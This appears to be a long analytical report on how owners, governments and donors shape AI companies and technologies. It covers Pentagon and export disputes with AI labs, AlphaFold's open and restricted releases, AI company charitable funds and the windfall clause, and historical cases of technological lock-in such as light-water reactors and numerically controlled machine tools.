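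Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil when it opened in December 2025. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to classified use for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. If so, the ban lasted only as long as Google's leaders wanted it to. The founders' successors and customers had no way to enforce it. Google's policy followed the bargaining power of its staff and the size of the market more closely than its ownership, which hardly changed.

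### Other ways to direct an AI company

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The law, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before any others. A company that wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, and its executives up to a year in prison. President Biden had used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models.

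Whether the act could override a lab's terms of use depends on what the government asks for. An order for Claude Gov without the two contractual limits would be relatively simple, since the Pentagon already had the model. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be more doubtful. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. No court has ruled on the point. The government also could not easily force researchers to do good work on a model they objected to.

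Without such a law, a president has less power. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

The government can also stop a lab from selling to others. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that in June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its latest Mythos and Fable models to every country and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use them. Just Security could not see why the order singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. An export order can threaten far more revenue than a lost defence contract, because a frontier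 lab sells to customers worldwide.

### Private AI companies and China's military

China's government has more ways to direct a company and faces fewer obstacles. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property and services. Communist Party committees operate inside most large private firms, and state bodies hold small stakes that carry special rights in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

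The Chinese military gets much of its access to AI through ordinary purchasing. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government encourages private firms and universities to sell to the armed forces. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the military from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes won many of them, but most of the organisations that won more than one were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. These suppliers probably sold to the military to make money, much as American companies do.

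A Chinese firm that objects to military use of its products has little chance of preventing it. In 2022 Unitree, a private Chinese robot maker, and five Western companies promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle that appeared to be a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military, but the military could have bought the robot from someone else.

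No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly refused the military and then challenged the government in court. Some may have refused privately. But Anthropic could publish its reasons, win an injunction within three weeks and keep doing business while it appealed. A Chinese company could not count on any of these protections against its own government.

Open-weight models reduce the owner's influence in both countries. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's main research academy, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop anyone who had already downloaded the model. That November, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Chinese developers now publish the best open-weight models, so China's armed forces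 can run them without asking for permission.

### What the veto is worth

A refusal blocks a use only if every capable supplier refuses. If n suppliers each refuse with probability q, independently of one another, the chance that they all refuse is

qⁿ

If each of four suppliers independently refuses with a probability q of one half, all four refuse one time in 16. If the fear of punishment lowers q to one fifth, all four refuse one time in 625. Retaliation against one company can thus make a joint refusal far less likely, even if that company never gives in.

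Labs do not decide independently, though. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and workers who could leave for a rival have forced employers to change course before. Sympathy among staff at different labs could lead several of them to refuse the same extreme request. A formal agreement between the companies would be riskier, because competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer may break antitrust law. Even if all four labs refused, the Pentagon could turn to an American open-weight model about six months behind the best, provided its licence allowed military use.

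A lab's veto is therefore more effective when the lab has a long lead. If only Claude could do a certain task, the Pentagon would have to wait or compromise, but it would also have a much stronger reason to try to override the refusal with the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic could survive the consequences of refusing because most of its customers were ordinary businesses and Lin blocked the widest penalties within a month. In November it sold about $94 billion of shares. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have gone bankrupt before any judge ruled. How much a founder loses by refusing therefore depends on the courts and on civilian sales, as well as on who holds the votes.

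There is no public evidence that the refusal stopped any particular act of surveillance or any weapon. Pentagon officials said at the time that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. The dispute may have had more effect on other labs' terms, since OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance only after the public compared it with Anthropic's. Such wording lasts only until the next contract, while limits that Congress wrote into law would bind every supplier and the Pentagon, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them.

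## When owners put science and humanitarian work first

The Pentagon could buy from other labs what Anthropic refused to sell. But when an owner wants AI to do something that few people will pay for, rivals may never do the work. The best-known example of such work is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2 won the field's main contest, in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

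### What Google gave away

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, and DeepMind released the program at the same time. A week later, DeepMind opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded research centre near Cambridge. The database started with about 350,000 predicted structures, including nearly every human protein. In January 2022, DeepMind added the proteins of 27 more organisms, 17 of them linked to neglected tropical diseases. By July, the database covered more than 200 million proteins, almost all that scientists had catalogued.

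The final training run used 128 of Google's AI chip cores for about 11 days, which would cost about $34,000 at the list price of roughly a dollar per core-hour. Salaries and failed experiments cost far more, and Alphabet paid for them. In 2019, Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

Alphabet also gave up little income by not charging for AlphaFold. If 30 drug companies had each paid as much for it as Celera's customers reportedly paid for gene data, Alphabet would have earned $150 million to $450 million a year, or at most 0.6 per cent of its 2021 profit of $76 billion. A start-up with the same invention would probably have had to sell it.

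Scientists would have had a similar tool even if Google had kept AlphaFold secret. David Baker's group at the University of Washington heard DeepMind outline its method in December 2020, built a system called RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day as the AlphaFold paper. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, but it was free. Google's decision to release AlphaFold therefore gave scientists better predictions and a nearly complete database sooner.

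### How access narrowed

In November 2021 Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to design drugs, with Demis Hassabis running it alongside DeepMind. In January 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if their projects succeeded.

DeepMind and Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3. It predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs, so it is worth much more to a drug company than AlphaFold 2. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind withheld the code. Scientists could use the model through a website for non-commercial work, at first for ten predictions a day. The website offered only a short list of small molecules, so they could not test new drug candidates on it.

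More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance wide access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and began offering the model's parameters to academics who applied for them.

| What | When it became available | Commercial use |
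|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 code | July 2021 | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 2 parameters | July 2021 | Allowed from January 2022 |
| AlphaFold database | July 2021, greatly enlarged in July 2022 | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 website | May 2024 | Forbidden |
| AlphaFold 3 code and parameters | November 2024, parameters on application | Forbidden |
| Isomorphic's drug design engine | Not released | Only by Isomorphic and its partners |

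Alphabet's controllers, DeepMind's leader and the line of research were the same in 2021 and 2024, but the cost to the company of a free release had changed. This is good evidence that the owner's generosity depended on that cost, though two releases are a small sample.

The restrictions did not hold companies back for long. In November 2024, about six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model with similar accuracy and a licence that allows commercial use. They could work that fast partly because the paper explained the method. Isomorphic has since become more secretive. In February 2026 it reported that its drug design engine had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a set of difficult cases in its own tests, but it did not explain how the engine works. Isomorphic also keeps the molecules it designs, subject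 to its contracts with partners.

### What the release did for research

AlphaFold greatly increased the number of proteins whose shape scientists could estimate. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that experiments had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58 per cent. Comparing AlphaFold with experiments alone overstates its contribution, because biologists could already estimate many shapes from those of related proteins. Akdel and colleagues (2022) compared AlphaFold with that older method in 11 species and found that it added confident predictions for about another 25 per cent of amino acids.

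A confident prediction can still be wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions with raw experimental data, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement. The predictions averaged 0.56, while the structures that experimenters had built from the same data averaged 0.86.

The predictions may still be good enough for finding drugs. In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, Lyu and colleagues (2024) searched huge libraries of molecules by computer for ones that might attach to either of two proteins in the brain. They ran each search with both the predicted shape and the experimental one, then tested the best candidates in the laboratory. About half of the candidates attached to one protein and about a quarter to the other, whichever shape they used.

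It is harder to show that AlphaFold changed what scientists work on. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), in *AI in Science*, linked the use of AlphaFold 2 with a rise of more than 40 per cent in the new experimental structures researchers submitted. Clinical papers were also about twice as likely to cite work that built on AlphaFold as to cite typical structural biology. But strong laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first, and might have done better than others without it. Comparing proteins that entered the database at different times, as Williams did with Celera's genes, would not fully solve this problem, because DeepMind began with the organisms scientists cared about most.

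Evidence about patients will take longer. In January 2026 Hassabis expected Isomorphic's first human trials to begin by the end of the year.

### What Google can no longer take back

The licence on the database and the AlphaFold 2 parameters is irrevocable, so anyone with a copy may keep using it and pass it on. The method is equally hard to withdraw. DeepMind never released the software it used to train AlphaFold 2, but an academic group called OpenFold wrote and published its own. Other developers, including some of Isomorphic's competitors, have built on the same ideas.

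Google still decides whether to predict the structures of newly discovered proteins, improve the old predictions with a better model, or release its next system. The public could take over some of this work. Google trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from an open archive that scientists had been building since 1971, mostly with public money. Any well-funded group can use that archive too.

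An owner can easily stop funding scientific work, as Meta did. In November 2022 it released its own free model, ESMFold, with more than 600 million predicted protein structures. The following year it disbanded the team. Scientists could still use the model and the predictions, but Meta no longer paid that team to improve them.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

An owner can also set money aside for other people to do scientific and humanitarian work. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares. Those rights pay out if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

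The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or about 0.025 per cent of its $167 billion in assets. It is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American requirement that private foundations pay out roughly 5 per cent of their investments each year. On $167 billion, that would be about $8.4 billion.

The 2025 figure is a poor guide to the foundation's intentions. The foundation began that year with only about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It received its present stake in late October, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash.

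In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, as a first step toward the $25 billion it had earlier promised for curing diseases and for "AI resilience" (preparing society for AI's risks). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. This is far more than in 2025, but at $1 billion a year, spending the full $25 billion would take until about 2051.

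Part of the delay is practical. The OpenAI Foundation describes its team as still small and is hiring for more than 20 roles, including one to run its work on Alzheimer's disease. Critics also suspect a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine have to think about investors, who may dislike large sales of OpenAI stock.

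Nearly all of the 2025 money went to community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them in December 2025. In October 2026 the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 groups. These groups may use any company's AI or none, according to the foundation's announcement, *Supporting Communities* (2026).

Anthropic's aid to charities is tied more closely to its own product. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's Claude Corps programme will pay for staff at at least 400 non-profits and give each one $10,000 and free use of Claude. This aid also works as marketing, because a charity that builds its work around Claude may well buy it later.

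### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund that would own 5 per cent of its shares. The transfer was complete by the company's stock market listing in November. At the offer price, the fund's non-voting shares were worth about $70.3 billion.

The board can add up to 2 per cent of the company's stock to the fund each time the share price passes a milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50 per cent above the offer price, and each later one is 50 per cent above the last. To stop a brief spike from counting, the price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also be above the milestone. If the price rose tenfold, to $830, it would pass five milestones and the fund could own about 15 per cent of Anthropic. If the fund had sold no shares, its holding would then be worth about 30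 times as much as at the start.

These rules come from Anthropic's final prospectus, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026). Anthropic's board will decide what the fund pays for until it approves separate rules. After that, co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark will manage the fund with Neil Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The fund is not known to have spent anything yet.

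Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. It says the fund might address problems such as workers losing out because of AI. The company rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company so that the fund could choose freely among different kinds of giving.

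Because Anthropic owns its fund, that flexibility could also let a later board change the fund's purpose, unless the coming rules prevent it. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a charity, so it must use its assets for charitable purposes, and state attorneys general can go to court if it does not. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when providing that benefit becomes costly.

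Anthropic expects about a fifth of its stock to go to the public benefit, but that includes the founders' pledges, which they can revoke. Staff donations are further along, and Anthropic matches them with new shares, which cost it $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

### The windfall clause

Both funds grow with the share price. An older proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), is based on profits instead. It suggests that AI companies promise, before anyone knows which will succeed, to give away part of any profit that amounts to a noticeable fraction of the world's output. The share they give away would rise in steps as profits grow, like income tax rates.

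The table applies their illustrative rates to a company that makes $3 trillion in a year when world output is $120 trillion.

| Part of the profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion (1%) | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion (10%) | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

A company that made a profit of $3 trillion in a year would owe $370.8 billion, about 12 per cent of it. Alphabet, which made about $132 billion in 2025, would owe about $120 million. A company might sign early because the expected cost is low and the promise might win it goodwill from staff and governments now. If its directors saw a one in 1,000 chance of making $3 trillion in some future year, the promise would cost the company about $371 million on average for that year.

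The company would also have a strong incentive to break its promise once it made the money. It could keep its reported profit low by spending everything on new data centres, or move its best model to a subsidiary that had not signed the promise. Humanity as a whole cannot sue, so some person or organisation would need the legal right to do so. John Bridge (2022), in *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem*, doubts that courts could make a company pay if advanced AI had made it extremely powerful. A government could tax the profits instead, but the company might have more influence over the government by then.

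OpenAI's former limit on investors' returns worked in a similar way. The first outside investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would have gone to the non-profit. OpenAI renegotiated this promise once profits that large looked plausible, before any investor is known to have reached the limit. It dropped the limit, and the non-profit got shares instead.

Giving shares in advance avoids some of these problems. A company can hide profits from a charity more easily than it can hold down its share price, because its founders and staff also want the price to rise. Once an independent charity owns the shares, the company cannot decide to keep them. Anthropic's arrangement has only the first advantage, because the company still owns the fund and the board can decline to add more stock.

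### Can giving change the technology?

A sceptic would say that all this money comes too late to affect AI's direction. The labs earn it by serving programmers, offices and advertisers, and giving it away afterwards changes who benefits but not what they build. Payments to people who lose their jobs would be an example. Anthropic's division of labour also supports this view. It keeps safety and biomedical research inside the company because that work also has commercial value, and leaves to the fund what the company cannot easily do. A donor whose wealth is in a lab's shares also has a reason not to interfere with the lab's most profitable business.

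Donors can nevertheless change which projects are worth doing. In 2009 the Gates Foundation and five governments promised $1.5 billion to raise the price that manufacturers would receive for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, found that poor countries caught up with the worldwide vaccination rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such promise. However, manufacturers had nearly finished developing suitable pneumococcal vaccines before the promise, so it mostly sped up production and delivery, and the case is weak evidence that donors can start a new line of research.

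How much the foundation's grants can change a field depends heavily on the field's size. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, so grants of $1 billion a year are too small to shift the company's focus away from its customers. But worldwide spending on research into neglected diseases is only about $4 billion a year. If the foundation spent its $1 billion there, it could change that field's direction within a few years, even though general AI models would develop much as before. Its plans for Alzheimer's disease may have less effect, because drug companies already expect a successful treatment to be very profitable.

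Google's leaders assigned their own researchers and computers to AlphaFold for years without depending on a grant. An outside donor could have offered Google money to do this, but could not have forced it to accept. The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it can both pay scientists and appoint the directors of the company whose models they might use. It could have OpenAI reserve a tenth of its computing power for work on diseases that attract little commercial research, but it is not known to have tried.

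## How early uses shaped later technology

Other groups built on AlphaFold's method soon after Google published it. Owners can steer a technology through its first uses only if such path dependence, where early work shapes what comes later, is common. Older technologies provide decades of evidence on this. Much of it is military, because armed forces have often been the first large buyers of new technology.

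### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents the model that economists most often use to explain path dependence. In the model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. This can happen because manufacturers learn from experience, or because users benefit when others choose the same technology. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway company, which gains more from a particular track gauge if more of the connecting lines use it.

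Suppose that half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each values their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 6, plus 1 for every earlier adopter of that technology. A buyer who prefers A will choose it as long as

10 + n(A) ≥ 6 + n(B)

where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and a buyer who is indifferent takes their favourite. Once B leads by five, even people who prefer A choose B. Each of those purchases makes B's lead larger, so nobody ever chooses A again. The same happens in reverse if A gets five ahead.

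Until then every buyer picks their favourite, so the lead moves up or down by one at random, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. An online guide, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, uses this comparison to show that one technology is certain to take over sooner or later. With these numbers it takes 5 × 5 = 25 purchases on average. (It would take about 20 if indifferent buyers tossed a coin.) When B leads by x, its chance of eventually taking the whole market is

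(5 + x)/10

One early customer can change these odds a lot. If the first customer orders a single unit of B, B's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent. An order for three units raises it to 80 per cent, and an order for five makes B the winner immediately. The customer can have this effect without caring what anyone else buys later.

A large enough early order can make a technology win even when most buyers prefer its rival. If 60 per cent of buyers prefer A and nobody places a large order, B wins only about 12 per cent of the time. An early order for three units of B raises its chance to about 43 per cent, and an order for five still guarantees that B wins.

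The outcome can be worse for everybody. Suppose A has more room for improvement, so that each adopter adds 2 to its value instead of 1. After an early order for five units of B, the next person who prefers A compares 10 for A with 11 for B and buys B. By the hundredth purchase, B is worth 105 to someone who prefers A and 109 to someone who prefers B. If the first 99 buyers had all chosen A, A would be worth 208 and 204 to those two people. No ordinary buyer made a mistake. Each purchase improves a technology for later buyers, but the person buying has no reason to take that into account. An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), also stressed that perfectly rational choices can add up to an inefficient result.

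The mistake also gets more expensive to correct. After five purchases of B, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade the next person who prefers A to buy A, but after 100 purchases the subsidy would have to be more than 96. This is why Arthur doubted that ordinary taxes and subsidies could easily undo lock-in.

Lock-in requires the benefits of adoption to keep growing. If only the first three adopters of each technology added to its value, adoption could raise B's value by at most 3. That is less than the difference of 4 in people's tastes, so both technologies would survive. The model also leaves out prices and owners. A company that owned A might sell its first units at a loss to stop B from getting ahead.

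### Trajectories and momentum

Buyers in this model choose between two ready-made options. The economist Giovanni Dosi instead examined how engineers decide what to develop. In *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* (1982), he argued that engineers in a field come to share a view of which problems matter and which kinds of solution are worth trying. They then spend years improving the same few qualities, such as the size and speed of a transistor, which Dosi called following a technological trajectory. An early customer can influence the trajectory by deciding which qualities matter, as American military and space agencies did when they paid for small, light and reliable electronics.

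The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the pressure that comes from people and equipment already committed to a technology. His 1969 article describes how the German company BASF learned to work with hydrogen at high pressure to make ammonia, which is used in fertiliser and explosives. Production began in 1913, and BASF's engineers then looked for other uses for their skills. They made methanol in the 1920s and went on to make petrol from coal, which cost far more than petrol from imported oil. By 1933 IG Farben, the group that BASF had joined, badly needed a protected market, so it sought out the Nazi government, which wanted fuel for war. That December they signed a contract in which the government guaranteed a price for the fuel.

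### From submarines to power stations

The Wright brothers' patents mostly moved money between aircraft companies, but the US Navy's choice of reactor seems to have changed what the nuclear industry built. A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. It can be small enough to fit in a submarine, but it needs enriched uranium, which the United States was already making for bombs.

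Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose a water-cooled reactor for the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, launched in 1954. He also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but the sodium leaked and the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. The Navy had therefore compared alternatives, but only for use at sea.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear technology, wanted a civilian power station quickly because Britain and the Soviet Union were building their own. It gave the job to Rickover's team and Westinghouse, the company that had built the *Nautilus* reactor. They adapted a design they had begun for an aircraft carrier, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete light-water stations at fixed prices.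 Both companies lost a lot of money on these early sales, but dozens of orders followed.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, concluded that light water reactors dominate the market largely because the Navy adopted the design early and developed it intensively. Experts considered other designs better, but by the time those designs were ready to compete, utilities and manufacturers had years of experience with light water. More than 80 per cent of the world's power reactors now use it.

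Public money helped to create this head start. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the Atomic Energy Commission's research took about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. Roughly 40 per cent of the commission's research was on power reactors, or between 4 and 8 per cent of all federal research spending. The government also limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. The value of this protection is highly uncertain, but the Department of Energy estimates that by 2005 it had been worth at least as much as the commission's whole research budget for civilian reactors from 1954 to 1972. This support helps explain why the United States had a nuclear industry, but it is a weaker explanation for the country's choice of reactor, because the commission paid for work on several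 designs.

Britain's and France's first large reactors made plutonium for bombs. Neither country had much enriched uranium, so both used natural uranium with graphite and gas, and their first power stations used the same materials. Canada, which had worked on plutonium production with heavy water during the war, built heavy-water power stations. Each country's civilian reactors therefore resembled its early work, although this was partly because of the fuel it could get.

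France gave up its gas-cooled design in 1969 and went on to build nearly 60 light-water reactors, at first under a licence from Westinghouse. A government willing to pay could evidently reverse its own earlier choice, though France moved to the design that was already becoming dominant worldwide.

It is less clear that light water was a mistake. The blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), which applies Hughes's idea to reactors, claims that light water blocked safer and cheaper designs. Experience with those designs does not support so strong a claim. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled stations ran years late and far over budget, and the gas-cooled station at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed in 1989 after a decade of poor performance. But engineers had built few reactors of either type, so they had few chances to learn from them, a disadvantage that path dependence predicts.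 Nobody can tell how good the alternatives would have become with as much money and practice as light water received.

It is also uncertain how much Rickover's choice mattered. American companies might have settled on light water even if the Navy had never wanted a submarine reactor, because enrichment plants were already running. The Navy's programme probably brought that outcome about sooner and made it more certain.

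### The Air Force and automated machine tools

In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed record-playback, a way of automating the machine tools that cut metal into parts. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In the alternative, numerical control, a programmer instead described the part mathematically and converted the description into instructions for the cutting tool.

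From 1949 the US Air Force paid for work on numerical control, most of it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It wanted manufacturers to be able to cut complicated aircraft parts from a single piece of metal. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of lecture notes on an essay by the historian David Noble, puts military spending on development alone at $62 million. The notes describe the result as unreliable value for money and too expensive for small private firms. The Air Force also bought more than 100 numerically controlled machines for its contractors, which gave toolmakers a guaranteed market and little reason to keep working on record-playback.

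In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argued that record-playback lost partly for non-technical reasons. It kept production dependent on machinists' skill, whereas managers wanted to plan the work themselves and reduce machinists' power over its pace. The Air Force could share that preference because it cared much more about performance and central control than about cost.

Britain had no such customer. Hamilton's (1997) thesis on the British electronics and machine tool industries describes four projects that developed automatic controllers in the mid-1950s. The companies abandoned all four after the expected market failed to appear. The comparison suggests that the Air Force's money sustained numerical control through its unprofitable years. It does not show that record-playback would have succeeded without that money. The Air Force also had a technical reason to choose numerical control,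 since some aircraft parts have curved surfaces that no machinist could have cut by hand for a record-playback machine to copy.

Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. One example is the exchange of letters between Kuttner and Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, the president of a small tool company in Michigan, objected that the large aerospace firms in the book owned fewer than 10 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in use. He argued that the typical users were small workshops, where the technology could give workers more planning to do. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history of how the technology began but was not convinced that automation almost inevitably reduces workers' skills.

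Both men were discussing the technology decades after the Air Force's first contracts, when other customers had already changed it. In the 1970s Japanese companies used cheap microprocessors to make simpler machines that small firms could afford. American toolmakers had concentrated on elaborate machines for aerospace, and in 1982 Japan overtook the United States and every other country in machine tool production. The Air Force's early purchases had long influenced American companies but did not constrain their foreign competitors. Even record-playback returned, in industrial robots that a worker programmed to paint or weld by guiding the arm through the job.

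### Where American invention grew after the war

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied everything that one wartime agency funded, which avoids the risk of choosing unusual cases because they make good stories. President Roosevelt created the agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), in 1941, building on a committee he had set up the year before. It signed 2,254 contracts with 461 companies and universities, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, and its contractors reported 7,910 inventions. At the height of the war, government-funded research produced nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

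The agency gave priority to work that would help win the war, which was very different from what inventors had been doing. Radar accounted for 6.6 per cent of the agency's patents, and ammunition and explosives for 5.8 per cent. Each had accounted for only 0.2 per cent of American patents between 1933 and 1940.

Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county. For each cluster they calculated S, the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that the agency had funded. They then compared clusters from 1930 to 1970 with the equation

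ln(patents) = β × ln(S) + cluster effect + year effect + other influences

in which β can differ from year to year. The cluster effect allows for permanent differences between places, and the year effect allows for changes that affected the whole country. What remains, β, measures how much faster patenting had grown in the clusters with more wartime funding. Before 1940 it was close to zero, so the clusters that later got the most money had not already been growing faster than the others.

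Patenting in the funded clusters jumped during the war, fell back when it ended and then rose for decades. According to the paper, a cluster with twice the share of wartime funding had 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. These percentages appear to be the values of β. In an equation with logarithms on both sides, doubling S multiplies patents by 2 to the power β, so a β of 0.2 means a 15 per cent increase and a β of 0.3 means 23 per cent. In the most heavily funded quarter of clusters, patenting was 60 per cent higher by 1970 than it would otherwise have been. The paper's summary gives a lower figure of 40 to 50 per cent.

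The extreme case was Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard, where the agency set up its main radar laboratories. It funded 45.5 per cent of the county's communications patents from 1941 to 1948. Communications patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, dropped back to its old level, and by 1965 was more than ten times what it had been in 1935.

#### Why the growth lasted

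Nearly all of the later growth came from patents that did not cite the agency's inventions, and most of it came from companies that had never worked for the agency. This means that wartime contractors improving their own inventions do not explain the growth. Continued government spending does not explain it either, since the effect was about as large in clusters that later received little public money as in those that received a lot.

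Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work created communities that then grew by themselves. New companies formed in the funded clusters, and existing ones moved their research there from other counties or other fields. Later patents increasingly cited local work, and the effect was about twice as large where there was a leading university. The technology kept its new direction, but the largest patent owner's share of each cluster tended to shrink, so the companies that dominated at first lost some of their control over it.

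The agency's effect came entirely from the 5 per cent of counties that had been the most inventive in the 1930s, so it strengthened existing centres of invention rather than creating new ones. The effect was strongest in electronics. The agency may also have picked technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway. The similar growth before 1940 makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because a technology that was just becoming practical would have shown no unusual growth beforehand.

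### More research or different research

A rise in radar patents could mean that people were inventing more overall, or that they had moved to radar from other work. Suppose two fields each have 100 units of research, and a military programme starts in one of them.

| What happens | Research in the military field | Research in the other field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 100 | 100 | 200 |
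| All research grows | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Only the military field grows | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Researchers change fields | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Growth across all fields increases the total amount of research without changing its direction. When researchers move from the other field into military work, the direction changes but the total stays the same. Growth in the military field alone increases the total and changes the direction. Counting only military patents would not distinguish the last two cases, because the count is 150 in both. The other field, however, loses half its research when researchers move and none when military research grows alone.

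The growth of wartime clusters is ambiguous in the same way, because some of it was invention that moved from elsewhere. Clusters with little wartime funding declined after the war, while companies moved research to those with more. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared the United States with Britain and France. Relative to technologies without wartime funding, American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50 per cent more after the war than patenting in the same technologies abroad. Among patents granted by the American patent office, the gap between American and foreign inventors was nearly 80 per cent.

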